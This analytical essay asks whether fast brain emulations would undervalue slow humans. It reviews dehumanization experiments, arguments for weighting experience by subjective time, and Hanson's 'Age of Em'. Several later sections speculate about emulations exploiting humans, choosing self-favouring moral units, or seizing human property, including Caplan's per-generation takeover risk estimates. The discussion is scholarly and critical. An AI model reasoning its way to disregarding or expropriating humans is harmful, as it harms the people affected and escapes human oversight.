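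In the third experiment, which tested cause and effect, 363 people imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for doing it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was named John and was ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure. The rest read only that he was a man. The table shows how willing they were, on average, to break his thumb, on a scale from one to seven.

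| Reason for breaking his thumb | John, with a personality | "A man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.13 | 4.04 |

Leaving out the stranger's personality made people more willing to hurt him for money but not to punish him. Of these results, this is the closest to the worry about emulations, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests because the difference between the two rows is not significant by the usual standard (p = .086).

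The readers simply knew less about the man, and none of them read that he had no mind. An emulation might likewise know little about its human electrician if it never watched the work and only read a report saying that "the contractor" had finished. That would be easy to fix, since a few lines about the electrician's life would take the emulation hardly any time to read.

The money seems to have mattered more than the description. Even for John, average willingness to hurt him was close to the middle of the scale, so many people would apparently hurt a man for $2 million right after reading about his hopes and insecurities. Leaving his personality out of the description raised the average by only three-quarters of a point. An emulation with enough to gain might likewise exploit people whose minds it fully recognized.

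The harm was also imaginary. Participants earned 25 cents for filling in a questionnaire, and none of them had a real chance to hurt anyone. People may be more squeamish in real life than they expect, or less so when the harm is distant and they don't have to touch the victim.

### When the harm comes first

The first three experiments treat dehumanization as coming before harm. In the fourth, Rai and colleagues tested whether harm leads to dehumanization. People imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10, then rated his mental capacities from one to five. They gave him 3.91, compared with 4.46 from people who had not imagined hurting him. Imagining the same pinprick as punishment for an evil stranger did not lower his rating.

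Other evidence comes from meat eaters, most of whom dislike the thought of animals suffering. They can reduce the conflict by deciding that the animals don't have much of a mind. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) first asked students to rate 32 animals, some borrowed from the 2007 timescale study. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing the students were to eat it and the more wrong they thought eating it would be.

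In the second study, 66 meat eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep. They read that one would graze in a paddock and the other would go to an abattoir. On average, they rated the grazing animal's mind 4.30 out of seven and the other's 4.08. They always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so answering the same questions again could have caused some of the drop.

The third study helps to rule that out. Students rated a cow or a sheep, then did an unrelated task for 20 minutes. They then sat in front of a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat and wrote an essay on how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others expected to taste an apple. Before any tasting, they rated the animal whose meat was on the table.

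Students who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind from 4.31 to 4.03, while the ratings of those who expected an apple hardly changed (4.40 and 4.38), even though everyone had thought about where meat comes from. Students whose ratings fell more tended to feel less bad, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of -0.19).

A large replication of the first two studies, *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), supported their findings but did not repeat the third study, which is the most useful one here. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) found something similar to the third study in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, in which people ate either dried beef or dried nuts. Eating beef reduced the moral concern people thought they owed animals. It also lowered the mental capacities they attributed to a cow, but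 only indirectly. This is nearly the reverse of Step 4, in which people first see less mind and then feel less concern.

The drop in the third study was only about a quarter of a point, and even the students about to eat meat rated the animal's mind at the middle of the scale. Apparently people can eat an animal without convincing themselves that it is mindless. An emulation that exploited humans might likewise need to lower its view of their minds only slightly to stop feeling bad.

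### Denying emotions to a group one's own side has harmed

Groups may do the same after a killing. *Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006) found that people infrahumanized another group when they felt that their own group was responsible for killing many of its members. That is, they attributed to the victims' group fewer of the emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as nostalgia or optimism. Knowing about the deaths was not enough to cause this.

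The participants had not killed anyone themselves. If emulations are similar, an emulation that had never mistreated a human might still have a motive to deny human feelings because other emulations had mistreated humans. It might feel guilty too, since collective guilt also rose in these studies. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people may make reparations to a group while seeing its members as less human.

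*What do I Care?* describes a related pair of experiments, one about indigenous people in Chile and one about the war in Bosnia. Reminding people of their own group's responsibility increased their empathy with the victims by making them feel more responsible, but also reduced it by leading them to attribute fewer of these emotions to the victims. Campaigners who accused emulations of exploiting humans might therefore get mixed results.

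Robert Brennan's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Models of Subtle Dehumanization in Social Psychology* (2024), casts doubt on this line of research. Brennan looked for infrahumanization of people harmed by climate change and by the fast fashion industry, a fairly ordinary case of exploitation. His participants thought the victims felt negative emotions, whether or not those emotions were uniquely human and whether or not the participants felt collectively responsible.

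Brennan studied different kinds of harm from Castano and Giner-Sorolla, so his result doesn't directly contradict theirs. People may need excuses more for massacres than for buying cheap clothes. But everyday economic harm is closer to what people fear from emulations, and for that kind of harm, the evidence that harm comes first and denial of mind follows is weaker than the meat studies alone would suggest.

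### Slowness as an excuse

People find reasons to think less of cows' minds even though cows are not especially slow. If exploitation comes first and the denial of mind follows, an emulation could find a reason to think less of human minds whatever their speed, though slowness would be a convenient one. For example, an emulation that wanted a man's house could tell itself that he would hardly notice being moved out before it was over.

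Even if denying mind is only an excuse for exploitation, it can still do harm. If the excuse makes exploiters more comfortable, they may continue for longer, and emulations that would otherwise have felt too guilty may join in. Emulations might also teach the excuse to newcomers who had never needed to justify anything. Bastian and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with meat-eating, where the habit of seeing food animals as having little mind can become part of a culture.

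The remedy depends on whether the denial of mind or the motive for harm comes first. Recordings of people, sped up to look natural to an emulation, could correct an honest mistake. An emulation that wanted people to look mindless would avoid the recordings, much as some meat eaters avoid films of slaughterhouses, so someone would have to change its incentives instead.

Researchers could test this by combining slow-motion films with Bastian's method. Some viewers would expect to earn money at the expense of the person in the film, and others would not. Slowness is an excuse for denying mind if it lowers ratings of the person's mind only among viewers who expect to profit, and a cause if it lowers them equally in both groups. Both could be true, with slowness lowering everyone's ratings but lowering them further among viewers who expect to profit.

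Rai and colleagues' fifth experiment suggests that these effects might not simply add up. It repeated the pinprick study, but with a sleeping stranger. Being asleep seems to have lowered his rating considerably. People who had no plan to hurt him rated his mind 2.85 out of five, compared with 4.46 for the waking stranger in the earlier study. Those who imagined hurting him for money did not rate him any lower. The researchers suggest that once a victim's mind seems sufficiently reduced, people have no need to reduce it further.

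A sleeping man resembles a slow one in some ways, since he looks still and everyone knows he has an ordinary human mind. People still gave him a lower rating, perhaps because they took the questions to be about what he could do at that moment. But he really was unable to plan while he slept, whereas a slow man is awake and thinking. If emulations treated slow people more like sleepers than like waking strangers, they could exploit them without first having to convince themselves that slow people had lesser minds.

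### The dispute over dehumanization

Some psychologists doubt that dehumanization causes much violence. Harriet Over argued this in 2021, and Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) summarize and answer the argument in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. Over and other critics observe that perpetrators often describe their victims as criminals or traitors, and only someone with a mind can betray a country. Even calling people vermin may be meant to humiliate them, which would assume that they have minds.

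Being less than human doesn't always put something in danger either, since people take good care of their dogs. On this view, calling people vermin expresses intense dislike, and that dislike explains the violence.

In 11 studies with 1,748 participants, Brennan, whose thesis Over supervised, found no evidence that people denied human traits or emotions to others. Participants' decisions about punishment depended on whether the offender seemed to have bad traits, not on whether he lacked uniquely human ones. This matters for the timescale halo because viewers thought people who moved at odd speeds had more bad traits, so they might treat them more harshly without seeing less mind in them. But Brennan's participants were deciding how to punish criminals, who had done something to deserve it.

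Studies of children also conflict. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* connects dehumanization of classmates who don't conform to gender norms with bullying. But *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization*, also about children's views of such classmates, did not find two of the subtler forms of dehumanization. Whether being unusual is enough to make someone seem less human may depend on how researchers measure dehumanization.

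Landry and colleagues tried to separate dehumanization from dislike. They first combined 120 earlier studies with 128,022 participants. People who dehumanized a group were more likely to support violence against it (a correlation of 0.35), and this held after accounting for dislike. Dislike barely predicted support for violence after accounting for dehumanization. Most of those studies measured only mild dislike, so the researchers also surveyed 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India, about real enemies and other hated groups. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence when the survey also measured hatred, disgust and contempt.

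Among 1,180 participants who had rated the other group well below fully human, 59% said they believed this literally. The other 41% said they had meant to express some other attitude, as the critics argue.

Landry and colleagues ran an experiment with 753 Americans, some of whom read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine. These participants were 0.59 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, to support war crimes against Russian soldiers. They also disliked the soldiers less, but Landry and colleagues attributed most of the drop in support to seeing the soldiers as more human. As with the halo studies, this kind of analysis can't prove which change came first.

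This is good evidence that dehumanization is more than dislike, but most of it isn't about denying minds. Participants rated how human a group was, often using a picture of an ape-like ancestor gradually becoming an upright man. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that denying someone's humanity differs from overlooking their mind, and think much of the dispute arises because researchers use one word for both.

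An emulation could do either without the other. It might regard biological humans as an earlier stage of evolution, and give them a low score on that picture, while fully accepting that they think and feel. Even an emulation running at human speed could have this attitude. It is hard to say whether it would be as dangerous as the same attitude between enemies at war. In the earlier studies that Landry and colleagues combined, dehumanization was most closely related to support for violence when the target was a wartime enemy or had broken moral rules.

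Researchers also disagree about the role of dehumanization in punishment. According to *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.37. Rai and colleagues reply to such findings that many measures count calling someone cold or unrefined as dehumanization, which makes dehumanization hard to distinguish from moral disapproval.

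There is more agreement about harm for gain. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, note that their critics accept that seeing less thought and feeling in victims produces apathy, which makes it easier to harm them for gain. The critics object mainly that Rai's definition leaves out other forms of dehumanization, which might contribute to violence that people see as righteous. The worry about fast emulations depends only on the claim both sides accept, because an emulation could take someone's land out of indifference, without hating him.

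### Bystanders

Indifference may matter most among people who don't take part in the harm. Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy for Jews rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred. This is a conjecture, and *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, acknowledges that little empirical evidence links dehumanization to mass violence. But if it is right, a few greedy emulations could exploit humans for as long as the other emulations didn't care enough to stop them.

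In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed more mind, not less, to robots, corpses and patients in a vegetative state when they saw them as victims of harm. A possible reason, which Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue for, is that people understand every moral wrong as one mind intentionally making another suffer. Someone who sees a cruel act may therefore assume that its victim can feel it, even if the victim is a robot.

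Anger at a wrongdoer can also lead people to attribute more mind to him. In Rai's fifth experiment, people who imagined pricking an evil stranger in his sleep as punishment rated his mind 3.60 out of five, compared with 2.98 from people who imagined no harm. Those who imagined punishing him seem to have wanted him to be able to understand why he deserved it. So an emulation with a grudge against humans might credit them with more mind than an indifferent one would, and still want to harm them.

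For slow people, the effect on witnesses is more promising. If people see a mind in a robot when someone mistreats it, emulations should see one in a mistreated human who looks motionless, and others might then defend him. But they would have to notice the harm, and even a violent shove would look gentle to an emulation watching live. If the harm were an unfair contract or a neglected repair, witnesses would see no blow at any speed, and someone would have to explain to the other emulations what had happened and whom it had harmed.

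## The argument that a fast mind's hour counts for more

An emulation could give humans lower priority even if it judged their minds correctly. It might watch a recording of a woman with a migraine, accept that she suffers just as it would, and still say that another emulation with a migraine should get help first, because the other emulation would experience far more pain than she would in the same hour of clock time.

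This argument assumes that emulations would have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle.

### The principle of subjective rate of time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a court sentencing an emulation to four years in prison. At a speed ratio of 1,000, four years by the clock would feel like 4,000 years to the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. They also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's, since the AI would experience each second of delay as a longer stretch of suffering than a human would.

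They suggest a principle that would settle such cases. Where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They offer this as an example of the kind of claim that fast minds would force us to consider, and say they are not arguing for it.

In a draft paper, *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) describes a choice that shows why the principle is attractive. You must endure an hour of constant pain, either with your brain at its usual speed or with it running twice as fast, which would make the hour just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the usual speed. But he denies that experiences have a built-in felt length, and admits that this makes it hard to say how much pain an hour contains.

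The principle covers only cases where duration matters. Breaking a promise to a fast emulation isn't a thousand times worse than breaking one to a human.

### An hour of pain and a whole life

Suppose a human and an emulation running 1,000 times faster have the same headache for one clock hour. The human feels an hour of pain, and the emulation feels 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks. If each subjective hour of pain is equally bad, the emulation's headache is a thousand times worse.

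Now compare their whole lives, supposing that each lives for 80 subjective years. The emulation's life would take 29 days by the clock, but it would have as many birthdays and as much time with its friends as the human. The principle favours neither life. Someone who counted clock time would get different answers to both questions:

| Comparison | Counting subjective time | Counting clock time |
|---|---|---|
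| One clock hour of the same pain | The emulation's is 1,000 times worse | Equally bad |
| One life of 80 subjective years | Equal | The human's counts 1,000 times as much |

Measuring experiences by clock time would protect humans, but it would also give them an excuse to treat emulations terribly. Someone who tortured an emulation for a subjective hour could say that it had lasted only 3.6 seconds.

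The two lives are equal only if the emulation dies after 80 subjective years. If it lived for as many calendar years as the human, it would experience 80,000 subjective years, and its life would again count for more under the principle, at least if a life's value grows with its length.

### Claims on money

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) extend the argument from pain to resources. In their terms, a "super-beneficiary" gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can, and a "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human. Speed could help make an emulation a super-beneficiary, but it wouldn't make the emulation a super-patient.

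An emulation could keep buying faster hardware to fit more subjective years into each calendar year, so it would have a use for money long after a rich human had run out of ways to extend her life. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in line with speed at first, then more steeply near the limits of the technology.

But speed alone doesn't make experience cheaper. If running 1,000 times faster costs 1,000 times as much, each subjective year costs the same at either speed. By the forum memo's estimate, an early emulation would cost at least $4,000 per subjective hour. Such an emulation might deserve to get a painkiller first, but it would have a weak claim to money that could keep a human alive for weeks. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware eventually to become cheap enough to reverse this comparison.

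A simple utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would then give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They point out that if humans kept just 0.01% of all resources, a utilitarian would lose almost nothing, while humans might still be over 90% as well off by their own standards as if they had everything, because the digital economy would be so rich. It is harder to ensure that fast minds would let humans keep that share once humans were greatly outnumbered.

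Shulman and Bostrom say only that subjective time "seems" to be the right measure, and they cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who don't argue for it either. The principle needs a better defence, because it could determine who gets most of the world's resources.

### Racing thoughts and a faster mind

People sometimes feel that time has slowed down. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour and who felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Phillips (2013) suggests that such accidents seem longer because people have many more thoughts than usual during them. But an experiment with frightening falls found no sign that people could see fast changes any better, so their thinking may speed up without their vision speeding up too.

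Bostrom and Yudkowsky say something similar about stimulant drugs, which may make a person jump from thought to thought without much changing the speed of the brain's basic processes. The principle doesn't apply to this kind of distorted sense of time or to mistaken beliefs about time. A man who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it lasted five is no better off for his mistake.

In a fast emulation, everything would speed up together, including whatever produces pain. Time would seem to pass normally until the emulation looked at the slow world outside. Its claim to more experience would therefore be just as strong if it never saw how slow humans and the rest of the world look.

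### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen argues that we have only a vague idea of subjective duration, and that the best theories of it make it look unimportant. One theory, which Phillips's account of accidents supports, says that an event feels longer when more thoughts accompany it. Mogensen finds this plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the thoughts alongside it move faster. If those thoughts make the pain more intense, it is worse because of its intensity.

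That seems right about the student in the car, but it is less convincing about an emulation, whose pain would speed up along with its thoughts.

In another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. A fast emulation would presumably have 1,000 times as many frames per clock second as a human. The obvious way to defend the principle is to count each frame of pain as one unit. Mogensen replies that some minds might have continuous experience, with no frames to count, and that eight hours of pain would surely be worse than one second for them too.

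He then looks for other reasons why more frames might be worse, such as that they might pick out peaks of pain that a slower mind would blur. Suppose that a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, and that the intensity alternates between 2 and 8. The badness is 25 for a mind that blurs this into a steady 5, but averages 34 for one that feels each level separately. But a steady pain would be no worse for the faster mind. An emulation whose simulated body sped up along with its brain wouldn't pick out any extra peaks either, because the peaks would come faster too.

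Perhaps pain instead comes in short bursts with gaps between them, and a faster mind has less empty time. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 20, the maximum is only 1.67. For it to be 1,000, an ordinary human hour of pain would have to contain just 3.6 seconds of actual pain. Even then, the faster mind would be worse off because pain filled more clock time, so this explanation doesn't support the principle.

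A reader commenting on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his argument, asked what would follow if the bursts had no duration. We could then only count them, so 1,000 times as many bursts would mean 1,000 times as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think more about.

In the same post, Mogensen answers an argument from intensity. We care how much an electric shock hurts rather than how strong the current was, so perhaps we should also care how long a pain seems to last rather than how long it actually lasts. Mogensen thinks this confuses the pain with its cause. If you touch a hot stove, the duration of the burning feeling matters, not the time your hand spent on the stove, but you can measure both with a clock.

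He doesn't claim to have proved the principle wrong, but he challenges its defenders to find a better theory. The challenge is reasonable, though people can be right that something matters before they can explain why.

### The same life at two speeds

Many people accept the principle because of a thought experiment, which Mogensen also discusses. Tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but each contains exactly the same experiences. It seems absurd to say that the slow simulation contains far more joy and suffering than the fast one.

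Mogensen asks what it means to say that the copies can't tell their lives apart. If we compare them after the same amount of clock time, one may be a baby when the other is middle-aged. Comparing them at the same subjective age assumes that subjective time is what counts. We might instead pair up their moments in any way, so long as the subject couldn't tell the paired moments apart. But then a constant pain lasting one second would be indistinguishable from one lasting two, at least for a mind with almost no memory, because each moment of the short pain can be paired with the moment twice as far into the long one. Yet the long pain is surely worse.

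This example doesn't settle the question for emulations. If both minds run at the same speed, the one in pain for two seconds does twice as much processing, whereas the simulated copies all do the same amount. A defender of the principle could say that two experiences are equally bad when the same mental events happen in both. On that view, the copies' experiences would be equally bad, and the two-second pain would still be worse.

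A reader of Mogensen's 2023 working paper, also called *Welfare and felt duration*, gave a similar reply, using the example of two identical brains that go through the same events at different speeds. Mogensen answered that experience happens in time, so a model of the mind that leaves time out must be incomplete. But he conceded that he had given no positive argument against valuing the two brains' experiences equally. In the working paper, he doesn't argue for clock time either, and he takes seriously the possibility that neither measure fundamentally matters.

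Pauses give the argument some support. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a puzzle from Shiller about pausing a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. If the subject feels nothing during the pause, as seems likely, then adding a short pause after every step shouldn't add any pain. One of Mogensen's readers pointed out that computers slow down in much this way. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves.

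On this view, two emulations could run through the same headache at different clock speeds on the same chip and suffer equally. Even someone who counted only the clock time that pain actually fills could agree. The principle is harder to defend when comparing an emulation with a human, because nobody knows how much of an hour pain fills in a brain or on a chip.

### Acting on a 10% chance

Mogensen's doubts might not change an emulation's decisions. In his forum post, he gives a 10% to 30% chance that animal species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, though he says his view isn't very stable. Jason Schukraft, whose research inspired the paper, had put the chance at 70%.

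Suppose an emulation gives the principle a 10% chance of being right and clock time a 90% chance. If a human's hour of pain counts as one unit, an hour of the emulation's own pain has a 10% chance of counting as 1,000 units and a 90% chance of counting as one. The average is about 101 units, so the emulation's pain still seems to deserve much higher priority than the human's.

If it counts its own hour as one unit instead, the human's hour is worth a thousandth of a unit with a probability of 0.1 and one unit with a probability of 0.9. The average is 0.9, so the emulation's pain is only 1.1 times as important as the human's. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and neither unit is obviously right, so an emulation that wanted priority could choose the unit that favored it.

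### What the argument would permit

If the principle is right, there is a good case for giving a fast emulation the first painkiller, because it would feel almost 17 hours of pain for each minute of delay. The human might not have to wait long, since an emulation doctor working at the same speed could spend a subjective hour on its patient in 3.6 seconds. But that doctor could treat 1,000 emulations in a clock hour, and if new ones kept arriving that fast, the human would never be treated.

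Pausing the emulation until the doctor was free would usually be better. An emulation could also slow down when it was merely impatient. If it offered to buy a man's house and he took a week to decide, it would wait 19 subjective years at full speed. It might say that the wait outweighed his wish to think it over, but if it could have slowed down, it chose to wait that long.

Speed doesn't obviously make a desire more important either. The reader who imagined the two brains also imagined two people with the same hopes, such as marrying and having children, but with one living through twice as much subjective time. He didn't think that person's hopes counted for twice as much. By the same reasoning, a fast emulation that wanted the man's house would not have a claim to it a thousand times as strong as his.

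Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat moral status as a separate question from the duration of experience. On the views they describe, moral status depends on capacities such as feeling and reasoning, which humans have however slowly they think. Moral status may also rule out killing people or stealing from them, even when someone else would gain more than the victim would lose. For example, a nurse with one dose of morphine may give it to the patient who faces the longer pain, but she may not steal the other patient's money to buy more.

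The simple utilitarian would not accept that limit. An emulation that cared only about total well-being could understand human minds perfectly and still take the land under a town for a data centre. It would have to believe that subjective time is the right measure, and also that a larger total justifies taking what belongs to others, which doesn't follow from the first belief.

Showing such an emulation recordings of people at natural speed wouldn't change its mind, because it hasn't misperceived them. Someone would have to argue with it about ethics, and could start by checking whether it applied the principle even when the result went against it, or was only using it as an excuse. If it applied the principle consistently, it would let an emulation running ten times faster have the painkiller first, and it would agree that saving a human with 40 subjective years left matters as much as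 saving an emulation with 40.

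## Robin Hanson's emulation society and the standing of slow humans

An emulation with decent ethical views might still harm people if its job rewarded it for doing so, or neglect them if it never had to deal with them. How often that happened would depend on how emulations earned a living, who owned the hardware, and what part humans played in the economy. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed published picture of an emulation society. Hanson assumes that emulations become cheap within about a century, then uses ordinary economics and social science to predict what would follow. He admits that many of his conclusions are weak guesses.

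In Hanson's main scenario, many billions of emulations live in a few dense cities and mostly work in virtual offices. Most are copies of about a thousand humans unusually well suited to the work. Competition keeps their wages close to the cost of running them. The era might last only a year or two of calendar time, but an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience it as one or two thousand years.

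### What speed would cost

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, because a brain consists of billions of slow cells working at once. With few processors, each has to simulate many neurons in turn, so the emulation runs slowly. Doubling the number of processors would halve the number of neurons each one simulates, so the emulation would run about twice as fast for about twice the price.

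Adding processors eventually stops helping. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates this limit from a neuron's reaction time, which is at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If simulating one firing took 10,000 of these switches, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a human before the price began to climb more steeply. Energy and cooling costs might lower this limit.

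The cost of memory limits how slowly it makes sense to run an emulation. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs twice the computing power but about the same memory, so slowing down saves little once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation running that slowly since the universe began would have lived through about a year.

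Today's simulations don't follow the proportional rule. Schöfmann and colleagues' model ran more slowly when they spread it over twice as many chips. Hanson assumes hardware designed specifically for emulations, and nobody has built such hardware.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Hanson explained his choice of a typical speed to a journalist for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He thinks minds become less adaptable with experience, which limits a useful career to perhaps a few centuries. If the economy changed too much during that time, an emulation's job would change before its career ended. So an emulation should run fast enough to fit its career into the time the economy takes to double, which Hanson puts at about a month. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a month lasts 83 subjective years.

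Emulations that ran much faster would find it harder to meet colleagues, because emulations in the same virtual room notice a lag if the computers running them are too far apart. Hanson calculates that at 1,000 times human speed, the computers can be up to 15 kilometres apart, which covers most of a city. At 10,000 times, they would have to be within 1.5 kilometres.

So the figure of 1,000 depends on the growth forecast. Hanson says the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. To fit the same 83-year career into that time, an emulation would need to run only five or six times as fast as a human. At that speed, it would see people moving slowly, but they would still be visibly moving.

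In an exchange with Hanson published by Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gives monthly doubling a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations exist. He expects an endless series of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws and shortages of natural resources. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming and before industry. He bases his forecast on those few past jumps in growth and on how quickly factories might copy themselves, so it is very uncertain. If growth were much slower, emulations would have less reason to run at 1,000 times human speed, though races between firms might still push them to speed up.

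### Bosses, retirees and shareholders

Emulations would choose speeds to suit their jobs. One steering a supertanker could run slowly, while one controlling a tiny factory would have to run fast. Hanson expects bosses and software engineers to run faster than other workers, because a single fast mind can coordinate more tasks. Emulations who often talk to one another would want to run at the same speed, so he thinks speeds would bunch into classes, each about eight times faster than the one below.

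An ordinary emulation would therefore know what it is like to be the slow one. Its three-second remark would seem to last 24 seconds to a boss in the next speed class up. Either could change speed for a meeting by moving to different hardware, so emulations would have plenty of practice meeting slower minds.

Emulations that could no longer compete for work would either stop running or retire to a much slower life. Running a retired emulation at human speed would cost about a thousandth as much as running it at its working speed. Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts. In a virtual space, other emulations would see them only on request. If emulations used the same settings for biological humans, those humans would be invisible by default rather than look like statues.

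Humans couldn't earn wages in this economy, but they would start out owning nearly everything. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes most of them living comfortably on their investments, far from the emulations' cities. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, so humans would be about 40 times richer even if their share of its wealth fell from 100% to 1%. Anyone without property would depend on charity, and emulations might help by offering to turn that person into an emulation.

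Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of this new world. Today's workers don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they know and care about pensioners. Many emulations would expect to be slow and retired one day, so they would have a selfish reason to protect slow owners even if they thought little of slow minds.

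But Hanson acknowledges that no emulation would expect to become human, so emulations could pass a law that protected retired emulations and left humans out. He recommends mixing human and emulation institutions, which would make it harder to rob one group without endangering the other.

### Why slowness would have low status

In Hanson's society, slow minds would have low status, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how they look. Running faster costs money, so slow emulations would often be poor. They would hear news late and take up fashions after faster emulations had dropped them. They would lose arguments because a faster opponent could think for longer between sentences. Bosses would be fast and occupy the best sites in the city centre, while retirees and humans would mostly live further out.

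Slow minds might even seem closer to death. If the era of emulations lasted two years, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed would experience only about a minute of it.

Hanson allows for some exceptions. A few slow emulations might gain respect for taking a long view, and others might trust them with long-term investments. Status would probably depend on an emulation's usual speed, so a boss who slowed down for an afternoon would not lose status.

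These reasons apply better to poor emulations than to biological humans, many of whom would be slow but rich. A woman who owned the building where a million emulations ran would hear news late and lose every argument, but the emulations might resent her and would be unlikely to forget that she existed, because they would still have to pay her rent.

Seeing someone as low status is different from seeing them as mindless. A duke who looks down on his gardener still relies on him to know when to prune the roses. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude but not respect towards humans. Gratitude makes little sense towards an object, so this suggests emulations would still see humans as having minds.

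Emulations would look down on humans in this way even if the 2007 experiments had found nothing. They would also be partly right, since humans would be worse at most jobs. Recordings played at natural speed might make people look alert and likeable, but wouldn't make them better at engineering.

Someone can also recognize that humans have minds and still give human survival little weight. In answers to Caplan published by Econlib (2016), Hanson rated a future where humanity reaches the emulation stage at 5, and one where biological humans then die out a year later at 4.9. Hanson doesn't think humans are mindless, and Caplan is sure he would be horrified if people he knew died this way. But Hanson was comparing whole futures, in which emulations would vastly outnumber humans. An emulation that made the same comparison might accept human extinction while still recognizing that humans have minds.

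### Caplan's criticisms

In a short assessment for Econlib (2016), Caplan estimates that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. He thinks an author who was truly neutral about whether emulations are conscious would have given humans about half the book. Hanson replies that very little happens to humans during the era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short.

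Caplan finds this reply bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wants to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and how their politics and religion would change. Hanson has a point that a year or two is too short for much of this to change. Still, 2% may be a fair guess at how much attention fast emulations would give humans.

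Caplan also thinks Hanson's hope for humans is much weaker than it looks. In an earlier critique for Econlib (2016), he supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property. Because many generations would pass in each clock year, he puts the annual risk at around 40%.

That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At a speed ratio of 1,000, each would last only ten subjective years. If generations last 25 subjective years, the risk is 18% a year, and if they last a century, as long as the careers Hanson expects, it is 5%.

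Caplan's calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent. But the danger could depend on something lasting, such as whether humans and emulations share a legal system. For example, there might be a 10% chance of a bad system, in which each generation has a 5% chance of seizing everything, and a 90% chance of a good one, in which none ever would. The first generation's risk would still be 0.5%, but the risk over 40 generations would be only about 9%.

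Caplan expects the risk per generation to rise, because emulations would soon develop a separate identity and lose their ties to humans, while humans would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is also pessimistic, arguing that such clever emulations should find a way to take humans' income. Hanson replies to Caplan that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

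Caplan argues that speed is dangerous because it gives emulations more time to turn against humans. His argument does not depend on how emulations see slow humans.

### Emulations as the victims

Caplan doesn't expect emulations to rob humans, because he thinks humans would choose docile people to copy. He thinks most emulations would in effect be slaves. Most humans wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death and see how much work they could do. The owner could then demand as much from every other copy and torture those that fell short.

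Hanson doubts that pain is a good way to motivate people whose work requires creativity and careful thought. He also told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages barely cover the cost of staying alive. Caplan points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. But that is only one case, and it doesn't show that the scientists would have done worse without the fear.

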